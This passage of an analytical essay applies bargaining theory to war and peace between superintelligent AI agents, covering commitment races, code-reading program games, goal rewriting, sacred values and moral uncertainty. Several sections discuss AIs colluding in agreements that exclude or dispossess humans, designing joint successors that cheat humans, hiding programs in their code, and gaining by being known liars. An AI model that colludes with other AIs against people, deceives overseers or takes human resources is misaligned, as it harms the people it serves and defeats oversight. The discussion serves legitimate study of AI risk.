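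Even when all these conditions hold, the calculation shows only that a better deal exists. The agents still have to find it and keep to it. We also can't use the calculation to predict how often wars will happen. Under its assumptions, every war results from a mistake or a failure of trust, but it doesn't measure how common those are.

### When the quarrel is about values

The calculation works even if A and B want different things for different reasons. The paperclip maximiser only has to compare the metal it would get from a treaty with the metal it could expect from a war, and it can do that without admitting that staplers have any value. The two agents can divide the metal even though they cannot compromise on whether staplers are worth making.

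Suppose one version of a program wants to fill the universe with red paperclips and another wants to fill it with blue ones. If fighting would use up resources and each has an even chance of winning, both should prefer half the universe to a war. One argument for inevitable war uses this example to conclude that the two must eventually fight to the death, because if red wins, blue gets nothing. That argument considers only total victory and total defeat, and leaves out a universe that is half red and half blue.

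The red and blue programs object to each other's paperclips only as a waste of material, but other agents might think that what their rivals want is bad in itself. The critical-level theorist in the example from population ethics thinks the totalist's ideal universe would be worse than an empty one. Such an agent considers it a loss when its rival gets resources and a gain when its rival's resources are destroyed.

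This narrows the bargaining range. Let h be how much each agent dislikes a unit of resources in its rival's hands, compared with how much it values a unit in its own. If the costs of war consist of resources that each side loses, the width of the range becomes

(a + b) × (1 − h) / (1 + h)

When h is 0, the range in the example is the original 0.50–0.75. When h is 0.5, it shrinks to about 0.58–0.67. When h reaches 1, the range closes, because anything that hurts one agent helps the other by the same amount. Mild hostility between value systems therefore leaves room for a division, though extreme hostility may remove it.

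The agents could then negotiate over the use of their shares as well as their size. The totalist might promise not to create lives below the critical level in return for more galaxies. The critical-level theorist would find the totalist's territory much less objectionable, and the totalist could make up some of its loss with the extra space. Such a deal would fail if either agent refused on principle to trade away what it thought was right.

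### Merging two goals

Under a territorial treaty, each agent has to guard its border and check that the other is keeping its promises. Instead of dividing the resources, the agents could build a single successor that works for both of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs might do this, or might find a way to fuse their minds directly, to avoid wasteful competition (*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

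The simplest joint goal is a weighted sum. If w is the weight on A's goal, the successor tries to make

w × (A's score) + (1 − w) × (B's score)

as large as possible. The scores need a common scale, because adding raw numbers of paperclips and staplers would favour whichever object was smaller and easier to make in bulk. One way to do this is to give each agent a score of 100 if it gets everything and 0 if it gets nothing.

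Suppose the two agents control two mines. The metal in the northern mine suits paperclips and the metal in the southern mine suits staplers, so the agents value them differently:

| | Value to the paperclip maximiser | Value to the stapler maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Northern mine | 80 | 40 |
| Southern mine | 20 | 60 |

If they split each mine in half, each agent scores 50. A successor that weighted their goals equally would use the northern mine for paperclips, because 0.5 × 80 is more than 0.5 × 40, and the southern mine for staplers. The paperclip maximiser would then score 80 and the stapler maximiser 60, so both would do better than by splitting each mine.

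The successor would use the mines in the same way for any weight on paperclips between about 0.33 and 0.75. Above 0.75, it would use both mines for paperclips, and below 0.33, both for staplers. If the odds and costs of war are the same as before, with the paperclip maximiser as A, war is worth 50 to the paperclip maximiser and 25 to the stapler maximiser. Both would accept a weight of 0.6 on paperclips, but the stapler maximiser would reject 0.8, because it would score 0 and do better by fighting.

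If all the metal is the same, weighting the two goals can leave one agent with nothing. A successor with a weight of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on staplers would get more from every tonne by making paperclips, so it would never make a stapler, and an agent that expected 40% of the metal in return for its 0.4 weight would get none. The designers could avoid this by fixing the shares directly, or by having the successor maximize the weighted sum of the square roots of the shares, so that each extra tonne counts for less. With the same weights, the square-root rule would give about 69% of the metal to paperclips and 31% to staplers, which both agents would prefer to war.

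In this example, a treaty that gave each agent the mine it valued more would produce the same result as the merger. A successor would have an advantage when circumstances changed. For example, it could use a newly discovered third mine at once, whereas two separate agents would have to negotiate again. But the agents would have to trust each other while building the successor, since either might try to hide a preference for its own goal in the design.

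Unlike the victory in the original claim, a merger would produce an agent that acts on both sets of values. The weight on each set would depend on what each agent could get by fighting. A weight of 0.6 on paperclips would reflect the paperclip maximiser's military prospects and wouldn't be evidence that paperclips matter more than staplers.

### Who expects superintelligent agents to settle

Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether there would be several superintelligences, but If Anyone Builds It gives reasons to expect that several would cooperate. Two of them might be able to inspect each other's minds and check whether a promise was sincere. If their minds were too hard to read, they might redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI to represent both. Humans have to rely on much weaker evidence, such as reputation and the wording of a treaty.

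But an agent can't check another's mind without access to it. Rival companies or governments might keep their systems' code secret from each other, and an AI might worry that its rival had shown it a harmless program while running a different one. Mutual inspection is therefore a reason for optimism only about agents that can arrange it safely, and some pairs would not be able to.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) offers some guesses about less ambitious improvements. AIs might send each other the internal representation of a concept instead of reducing it to a single word. They might also respond faster. The post's author sometimes gives up on using a copyrighted image because finding out whether the owner would agree takes too long. If AIs could settle such questions almost instantly, they could make many deals that humans don't bother to negotiate. This would help most with everyday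 trade, because two agents on the brink of war would already have a strong reason to spend time talking.

Some commentators on AI risk apply economic models of war to machines. They note that these models often assume people, firms and countries care nothing for one another, yet rarely predict war as the normal result. If war is rare because of the losses it causes, AIs with unfamiliar goals should face those losses too. The commentators add that most people expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds copied onto computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming much more powerful. They see no reason to expect otherwise of AI just because its values are different.

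Others reply that people expect engineered humans to be peaceful because they imagine them with human sympathies. They add that researchers still disagree about why wars happen, and that many realistic changes to the simple model produce war. This second point is a fair warning against confidence, but it does not support the original assumption that a conflict of values is enough to cause a war, because the changes that produce war in these models mostly concern information and trust. *Conflict*, section 7.4 of the textbook AI Safety Book, also uses bargaining theory to explain fights between AI agents, and lists shifts in power, poor information and indivisible prizes as the main dangers.

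Another argument for coexistence comes from nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other, but moving away is usually easier for a swimmer than exterminating the jellyfish. On this view, greater intelligence would make it easier both to destroy a rival and to avoid one, so intelligence alone does not make destruction more likely.

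These examples apply less well to agents with unlimited ambitions. Humans leave jellyfish alone partly because they have no use for most of the sea. A paperclip maximiser would eventually have a use for everything, so it could avoid a stapler maximiser only until their territories met. They would then need an agreement. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers it possible that several AIs would reach a fairly stable balance, partly competing and partly cooperating, well after AI had transformed the world.

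Human history is a mixed precedent. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a LessWrong post, compares humanity to a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations have visited. The nations stand for AIs that might ally with each other despite their opposed goals. A commenter objects that real colonial powers fought each other repeatedly, with different tribes taking different sides. This is good evidence that stronger parties do not automatically unite against a weaker one. But those powers could not read each other's intentions or build a joint successor, so their wars are weaker evidence about agents that could.

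### A peace that leaves humans out

Superintelligent agents could reach a peaceful agreement that is disastrous for everyone else. The bargaining range depends on what each side could get by fighting, and humans might get very little. If A is a group of AIs and B is humanity, the most the AIs would concede to avoid a war is (1 − p) + a, which is humanity's chance of winning plus the AIs' losses from fighting, as a share of the prize. If humans had a 1% chance of winning and the AIs' losses would equal a thousandth of the prize, the AIs would concede at most 1.1% of it. If humans had no chance, the AIs would concede at most 0.1%.

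The AIs might also respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to a farmer who takes eggs from his hens, which doesn't make his neighbours think he would steal from them. An AI could likewise take what humans own and remain a reliable partner for other AIs.

An agreement could exclude humans without mentioning them. For example, an AI might promise never to use certain weapons against any agent that can read its code and has made the same promise in a form the AI can verify. Another superintelligence could meet both conditions, but humans probably could not meet either. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if two AIs invited humans to help design a joint successor, humans would be unlikely to recognise a design that cheated them.

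Laws written in advance might not help for long. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, and require the human residents to obey them. They expect the humans to end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could predict how or when.

Humans would have more to offer if the AIs were close rivals. Colonial powers sometimes needed local allies, and an AI might want human help against another AI if humans controlled power stations or chip factories that it could not quickly replace. This advantage would disappear once the AIs made peace or replaced those facilities. After that, humans would depend on at least one AI caring what happened to them, much as pets depend on people passing laws to protect the animals they like.

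## How bargaining between very capable agents can still fail

Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both prefer it to war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sorts the ways this can happen to rational agents into three kinds: they may hide information from each other, be unable to make binding promises, or commit themselves to different peaceful settlements and discover too late that the two are incompatible. In each case the agents themselves regard the war as a waste, because some other outcome would have been better for all of them.

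Clifton puts conflicts that only outsiders consider wasteful in a separate category. Two machines might fight over a planet and kill everyone on it without losing anything either of them cares about. More intelligence would not prevent such a war, because neither machine would be making a mistake. It might prevent other kinds of conflict, depending on their cause.

### Hidden strength

As in the earlier metal example, two agents can't settle if they disagree too much about their odds of winning. Say A puts its chance of winning at 80%, B puts A's chance at 30%, and war would again cost A 0.1 of the prize and B 0.15. A then wants at least 0.70 of the prize, but B will offer at most 0.45.

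Greater intelligence would reduce disagreement caused by poor reasoning. It helps less if each agent knows something about itself that the other doesn't, because war can then break out even though nobody has miscalculated. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and a war would lose each side 0.1. B's army is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak B will accept anything above 0.2, but a strong B will fight unless it gets more than 0.6. If A offers slightly more than 0.6, it avoids war and keeps nearly 0.4. If A offers slightly more than 0.2, it keeps nearly 0.8 when B is weak but fights a war worth 0.2 to it when B is strong. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth about 0.65 on average. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 25% risk of war, and a more intelligent agent with the same information would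 do the same.

A can't simply take B's word that it is strong, because a weak B would also like to look strong. If agents can prove their strength, honesty may spread through a process economists call unraveling. The strongest agents offer proof because it makes their rivals back down. Any agent that shows nothing is then known not to be among the strongest, so the next strongest also gain by offering proof, and so on down the scale. Eventually everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and uncertainty about strength is no longer a reason for war.

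Unraveling can fail when an agent can't prove its strength without also revealing something its rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. The second has a weak point in one of two places, and the first doesn't know which. The first would not attack on a guess, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. But any inspectors it sent to measure the second country's army would also discover the weak point, so the second country refuses inspection even if its army is strong. The first still thinks the army is probably weak and makes a low offer, which leads to war. Secret weapons create a similar problem, because an agent that proves it can break into its rival's computers may show the rival what to repair.

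DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. An agent reveals its strength only if the other has already committed to a particular agreement and to not exploiting what it learns. For example, the two might agree to hold a lottery whose odds match their real chances of winning a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability always have an efficient equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for another. But there may be several such equilibria, and the agents still have to settle on the same one.

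AIs might share only agreed information by putting copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. But each agent would have to prove that it actually ran on the code it had shared. Agents trained separately by different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for the scheme, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

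Superintelligent agents would presumably be better at judging whether a rival would fight, but Clifton suggests that they might run into fundamental limits. How willing a vast civilisation of AIs is to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could find out only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

An agent might also prefer not to be trustworthy. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If they can't tell which it is, they raid only the surrounding fields. An AI known to be incapable of lying will say its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak castle, and it loses the castle half the time. An AI known to lie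 can't convince anyone of anything, so it always suffers a raid. If a destroyed castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 10, the honest AI loses 50 on average and the liar only 10.

### Simulating the war

Commenters on the LessWrong post about *Alpha Centauri* discuss whether a trusted third party could simulate a war instead of the two sides fighting it. In the first version of the idea, both sides would describe all their capabilities to the third party, which would announce each side's chances of winning. One commenter objects that this works only once. If Alice expects to crush Bob but hears that he has a 50% chance, she will guess that he has found a flaw in her defences and look for it.

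In a revised version, Alice and Bob sign a treaty before the simulation begins that covers every possible result. If the simulated Bob wins with a secret weapon, Alice learns about the weapon but has to give up what she would have given up after losing a real war. Either can refuse to take part, but once they have agreed, neither can reject the result.

The same reader replies with a small game. Bob has a secret exploit half the time. A war transfers 20 from the loser to the winner, and the fighting costs the winner 2 and the loser 10, so the winner gains 18 and the loser loses 30. Alice always wins unless Bob has the exploit and she is unprepared, in which case each has an even chance. For 3 she can prepare, which makes the exploit useless. If Bob always proposes arbitration, Alice's average payoffs are:

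| Alice's response | Bob has no exploit | Bob has the exploit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept arbitration | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Fight unprepared | 18 | −6 | 6 |
| Prepare secretly, then fight | 15 | 15 | 15 |

An arrangement in which Bob always proposes arbitration and Alice always accepts would not last, because Alice does best by preparing and attacking. The reader found 17 equilibria for this game, all with at least occasional war.

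In those equilibria, Alice gains between 6 and 8 on average, and Bob loses between 13 and 18. If they always used arbitration, Alice would gain 10 and Bob would lose 10, which is better for both than any of the equilibria. They can't reach this outcome because Bob's proposal gives Alice a chance to prepare, and she can't promise beforehand not to use it. Both would gain if she could bind herself to accept arbitration before Bob chose what to do.

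Simulated war therefore works only if the agents can commit to accepting the result. A third party could make the loser comply, but if it could force two superintelligent agents to obey, it would be more powerful than either and could probably stop them from fighting without a simulation. Without such an enforcer, the agents would have to build the commitment into their own code and prove that they had done so.

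### Shifting power

Suppose A and B have a prize of 1 to divide this year and another next year. If they fight this year, the winner gets both. A has a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 20% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. War reduces A's payoff by 0.1, as before, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most all of this year's prize. Next year, war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, so B will have no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A, so A attacks now.

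B would give up more to avoid a war this year, which is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.15 = 0.45 to it. If B gave A all of this year's prize and guaranteed it 0.4 of next year's, A would get 1.4 and B would get 0.6. But A knows that once B is stronger, B will do better by breaking the promise.

The example assumes that B will dictate the terms next year. If A could instead get the most B would concede to avoid a war, which is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, peace would be worth 1.35 to A, and A would wait. So a decline in power does not always lead to war, even when promises are worthless.

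If agent A is losing power relative to agent B, A may attack early because B can't bind itself to keep a deal once it is stronger. Better foresight doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a less perceptive A might not notice its decline until it was too late to attack. Intelligence would help if it let B make a binding promise, for example by building a joint successor that neither agent could later alter.

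Goldstein considers shifts in power a major danger in a conflict between AI and humanity. AIs improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers give them more data and computing power, and they may learn to improve themselves. Rational agents may be able to reach a bargain during a gradual shift, but a sudden one gives the declining side a stronger reason to attack first. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift.

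This argument applies to two AIs if one expects the other to pull ahead. If both improve at the same pace, their chances in a war need not change. But some agreements would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of humans and AIs bargaining over whether AIs may improve themselves. Any compromise that allowed some improvement would strengthen the AIs in the next round of bargaining. Two AIs dividing up chip factories would face the same problem, because whichever got more factories could use them to demand more later.

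Goldstein's points about poor information apply less well to a war between AIs, because some depend on differences between people and machines. Humans might assume that AIs will always be docile and so feel certain of victory, and they might not know how well weapons designed against people would work on computers. AIs would be less likely to misjudge each other in these ways. But superintelligent agents would have no earlier wars between such agents to learn from, and two that had learned in different ways might draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

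Goldstein also discusses how wars stay limited after they begin. Suppose each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should then hold back only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have coordinated on obvious limits, such as not crossing a river or not using gas. He worries that humans and AIs would lack such limits, because an AI might have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for it sparing ours. Two AIs would have more in common, and each might spare the other's backup copies, for example. But they would still have no precedent for which limits to expect.

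Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because bargaining models don't apply to parties as unequal as a person and the ants they step on. The models would apply to superintelligent agents of similar strength.

### Commitment races

When A's share could be anything between 0.50 and 0.75, the agents still have to choose a figure. Suppose A rewrites its code so that it will go to war unless it gets 0.74. B would get 0.26 by giving in and 0.25 by fighting, so B gives in. But if B had committed first, it could have demanded 0.49 and left A with 0.51.

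Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices have a reason to bind themselves as early as possible. He compares them to two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. Which agent moves first depends on what each has learned about the other before choosing, not necessarily on which acts earlier in time. A very capable agent might give in to a demand it has only predicted.

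If A and B bind themselves at the same time, their demands of 0.74 and 0.49 add up to 1.23, and they go to war. They could foresee this and still take the risk. Suppose A expects to get 0.60 if neither agent binds itself and 0.51 if only B does. If A binds itself, it gets 0.74 if B hasn't done the same and 0.50, the value of war, if B has. Binding itself is the better choice for A unless it is more than about 93% sure that B has bound itself. For B, the threshold is 90%. If each agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has bound itself, both will bind themselves and end up at war.

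Bargaining can fail even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullies but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's idea of a reasonable request as bullying, and neither can back down, even if both have become far more intelligent since making their commitments. Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a serious problem, and in later comments he expected advanced AIs to handle it better than humans do.

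One possible defence is to make tough demands unprofitable. Clifton mentions a bargaining rule that Yudkowsky illustrates with a game in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. A player who thinks $5 is fair, but whose partner insists on $6, agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The partner then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so insisting gains them nothing. If the partner sincerely believes $6 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times in six, which is much better than a guaranteed war. Yudkowsky admits that he can't derive the rule from a general theory, and others who have worked on the problem for years don't know how to extend it beyond simple games.

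An agent could also refuse to look at its rival's commitments. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see that the other has thrown out the steering wheel, so throwing it out brings no advantage. Kokotajlo replies that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, since the driver has decided to ignore whatever the other does. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally relied on a similar defence. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then claimed only that the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

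### Agents that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied games in which players choose computer programs to act for them and each program can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays all other programs, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a more flexible program that simulates its opponent and usually does what the opponent would do. It also has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

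These programs can make promises credible, but they don't prevent players from making incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives an example in which two players must choose between two slots. They prefer different slots, but both do badly if they don't choose the same one. A flexible program might choose its owner's preferred slot unless it faces a program that always chooses the other slot. A player who expects to face this flexible program does best by submitting an inflexible one. If both players reason this way, they both submit inflexible programs and get the worst result, because neither program changes its choice even though each can read the other perfectly.

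Agents could agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, in which incompatible commitments lead to a second round of bargaining, then a third if the second fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a kind of fallback that guarantees every agent does at least as well as it would have without it, however the agents would have behaved. They can therefore accept it without agreeing on how likely a war is.

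For example, A and B might agree that if their demands clash, A will get 0.60 of the metal and B will get 0.40. Both would prefer this to war. But A would then do better by making the tough demand of 0.74 whatever B did, because it would get at least 0.60. Clashes might become more common, and B might end up with less than it would have without the agreement. The fallback is safe only if it leaves the agents' original demands unchanged and each agent convinces the other that it has not become tougher. Clifton notes that at least one version of the idea relies on a strong ability to make commitments and disclose information.

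A related proposal would make threats less harmful. Developers could give an AI a surrogate goal of preventing something harmless, such as simulating clouds, so that it would take a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against its owner. A blackmailer could then gain just as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer carried out the threat.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

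An agent normally has good reason to protect its goal, because it judges any replacement by how well it would serve the present one. Miller and colleagues point out that rivals can give an agent a reason to change its goal. A paperclip maximiser might expect to produce more paperclips if other agents could see that it had started to care about their goals too. This requires that the maximiser care how the other agents treat it, and that they be able to observe at least part of its new goal. An agent with no serious rivals would therefore have no reason to make this kind of change.

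An agent could also become a tougher negotiator by changing its own goals. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that had made itself prefer nothing to any share below $80 would probably get $80, because it would not be bluffing. If both agents had done this, they would get nothing. Changing goals is therefore another form of commitment race, except that the agents can no longer regret their demands.

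Changing goals by agreement carries a different risk, because a series of such changes can leave an agent opposed to what it originally valued. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to give equal weight to both objects. They later meet a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Judging by their shared goal, the allies expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip, so they agree. After both changes, the original paperclip maximiser wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

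The agent could have protected itself by refusing any later change that its first goal would not approve. But allies might worry that an agent so attached to its first goal could return to it. They might also suspect that it had hidden a program that would eventually restore the old goal. Even the agent might be unsure, since an earlier version could have hidden the program and erased the memory. It would have to spend resources searching its own code, which makes this kind of promise less attractive.

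If many agents with the same technology were competing for survival and could not agree to limit the competition, Miller and colleagues think they might all end up with nearly the same goal. Each would keep giving up more of what it originally wanted in order to become a more attractive ally or a more intimidating enemy. The agents could instead settle into a stable mixture of aggressive and passive types, in which the aggressive ones would get their way against the passive ones but fight damaging battles with each other. In either case, an agent that won a war might have few of its original values left.

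### Wars that cost the agents little

Some agents might prefer conflict to any deal their rivals would accept. Clifton describes a purely spiteful agent, which only wants its rival to do badly, and an unforgiving one, which would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. He considers such extreme cases unlikely. Milder versions could still narrow the bargaining range, which would make the other problems more dangerous.

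Training could produce spiteful preferences by accident. If developers select the AIs that perform best relative to their opponents, an AI can succeed by harming an opponent more than it harms itself. Developers could avoid training AIs in this way, but a spiteful AI would not become less spiteful just because it became more intelligent, and it might only find better ways of doing harm.

### The order in which abilities arrive

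Most of these remedies require agents that can inspect each other's minds or build successors that others will trust. AIs might learn to launch devastating attacks before they can do either. Clifton argues that early AGIs in this position might be little better than humans at avoiding war. Even an AI that knew how to make itself more transparent might hesitate, because its rivals could gain a decisive advantage while it worked on the new design.

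Partial progress could also be harmful. If AIs became better at making credible threats before they could reliably keep those threats from leading to conflict, they might make more threats and have to carry out more of them. Mature superintelligent agents might have excellent ways to keep the peace, but an earlier war between their less capable predecessors could have left only one survivor.

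## Whether belief in moral truth makes compromise harder

The paperclip maximiser can bargain over metal without having any opinion about whether paperclips are objectively good. An agent that believed in moral realism might think that its rival was mistaken about right and wrong, and that any metal it conceded would go to a wrong use. That could make the agent refuse to compromise, but it could also make the agent wonder whether it was the one who was mistaken.

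### Agreement as complicity

In the metal example, A has a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting would lose A the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize and B 0.15, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75. Suppose A thinks that B's use of the metal is wrong, and that signing a treaty that allowed it would make A an accomplice. Let c be how bad A considers this, as a fraction of the prize. A share of x is then worth only x − c to A, so A signs only if x is more than 0.50 + c. If c is 0.1, the bargaining range shrinks to 0.60–0.75. If c is 0.25 or more, the range is empty, because B would rather fight than concede what A demands. If both agents object in this way, the range closes once their two values of c add up to 0.25, their combined losses from fighting.

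A objects to agreeing that B may have resources, which is different from simply disliking that B has them. If A fights and loses, B misuses all the remaining metal, but without A's consent. War can therefore seem morally cleaner to A than a treaty, even though defeat would leave B with far more metal. A lottery can settle other disputes over indivisible prizes, but it doesn't avoid A's objection. By agreeing to a draw with the same odds as the war, A would consent to a 40% chance that B gets everything.

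The effect is milder when an agent cares so much about a cause that its own losses no longer matter to it. If A ignored its losses from war, it would demand at least 0.60 instead of 0.50, but B would still concede up to 0.75. The range of deals both would accept closes only if B ignores its losses too.

### Experiments on sacred values

Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade for material benefits "sacred values". In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how people in the West Bank and Gaza react to offers that involve such values. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

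All the participants opposed the compromises, but some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. The researchers call these participants moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists on giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists on the right of return.

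Each participant judged one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank as part of a two-state solution. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession made no practical difference, since Israel would not take in any refugees under the basic deal either.

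Settlers and students who were not absolutists opposed the deals less when the deals included an added incentive, while absolutists responded with more anger and more support for violence. Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. The odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell by about three-quarters. Participants were no more confident that the deals would succeed, so the concessions did not work by making peace seem more likely.

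The complicity penalty can represent both results. If c is 0.2, A accepts any share above 0.70, so it accepts 0.72. Suppose B adds a payment worth 0.03, and A regards it as a bribe, which raises c to 0.3. A now requires more than 0.80, so it rejects the new total of 0.75. A symbolic concession instead lowers c without changing anyone's share.

Material offers can also backfire when the value at stake is neither religious nor ancient. In *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), an extract on the political blog The Dish, Atran reports that this happened over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. Sacred values are not necessarily infinitely valuable, since people can sometimes trade one for another. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with North American students, had also found people fairly good at compromising on supposedly absolute values. *Reframing Sacred Values*,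 which draws on surveys from the same conflict, suggests that reframing a dispute can help overcome the barrier.

These results are strong evidence of what people say, though nobody in the experiments had to accept or reject a real treaty. They are weaker evidence about moral realism, because the researchers asked whether participants would trade a value, not whether they thought it was objectively true. A settler might refuse to give up land out of loyalty to a people, without holding any theory of ethics. Ginges and Atran cite group identity as well as sacred values to explain why people act on principle rather than on likely outcomes.

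A superintelligent agent might be unable to feel outrage. But if it followed a rule against selling something, a higher price would not persuade it, and a symbolic concession would help only if the agent cared about what its rival was willing to say.

### Certainty and fanaticism

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. It argues that fanaticism worsens four of five common causes of war.

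One of the four causes is overconfidence, because a side that believes God or history is with it may demand more than its rival will concede. Althaus and his co-authors give the example of ISIS, which had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it took on a coalition backed by the United States, whose military spending ran to hundreds of billions. A second cause is that fanatics have trouble making deals, because their threats are more believable than their promises. If someone thinks you are evil and deserve to suffer, you may believe them when they threaten to kill you but not when they offer to help you. The other two causes are sacred values and leaders who don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start.

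According to the essay, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. These classifications are the essay's own, and it describes many of them as uncertain. The method also can't show how many people would have died if the same leaders had been merely ambitious. One critic argues that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were worse, and had more to do with unequal power than with fanaticism.

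Judging by the record, certainty is a bigger obstacle to compromise than moral realism. Some of the fanatics were communists whose confidence came from a theory of history. Althaus and his co-authors also distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence. They also imagine a "Bayesian Nazi," who holds Nazi beliefs but treats them as probabilities. Unlike an ordinary Nazi, he would be open to argument and could change his mind, even if both were moral realists.

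A superintelligent agent would be less likely than ISIS to misjudge its chances of winning, but it might hold its values just as firmly. Althaus and his co-authors doubt that more knowledge would cure many people of fanaticism, since those who think scripture cannot be improved may not want new information to change their beliefs.

### Doubt as a restraint

Someone who believes in moral truth can be unsure whether they have found it. Suppose A wants whatever is truly good and is 70% confident that its own plan for the metal is right and 30% confident that B's is. If metal used on the wrong plan achieves nothing, a unit of metal is worth 0.7 to A in its own hands and 0.3 in B's. A would still prefer to have all the metal, but it counts everything the war destroys as a loss, including B's metal, which might have done some good.

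With these doubts, A will accept any share above about 0.31 to avoid war, whereas without them it would demand 0.50. If B has equally strong doubts, the bargaining range widens from 0.50–0.75 to about 0.31–0.94. If each agent thought the two plans equally likely to be right, both would prefer any division to a war.

This assumes that the wrong plan is merely useless. Suppose instead that each moral view condemns the other's plan as strongly as it praises its own. With 70% confidence, A values a unit in its own hands at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a unit in B's hands at −0.4. Doubt shrinks both values by the same proportion, so the bargaining range stays closed, as it would if both agents were certain. Moral uncertainty therefore does little to make peace more likely when the two views are most opposed.

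Doubt also gives an agent a reason to keep its rival alive. Althaus and his co-authors set out an argument that a wide range of viewpoints makes people more likely to discover the moral truth, if there is one. A conqueror that silenced everyone who disagreed would lose the critics most likely to notice its mistakes. They add that the argument doesn't extend to fanatics, who would use their place in the discussion to shut it down. The argument may not give a superintelligence a reason to spare its rival either, because an agent that could copy its rival's mind might win the war and consult the copy afterwards.

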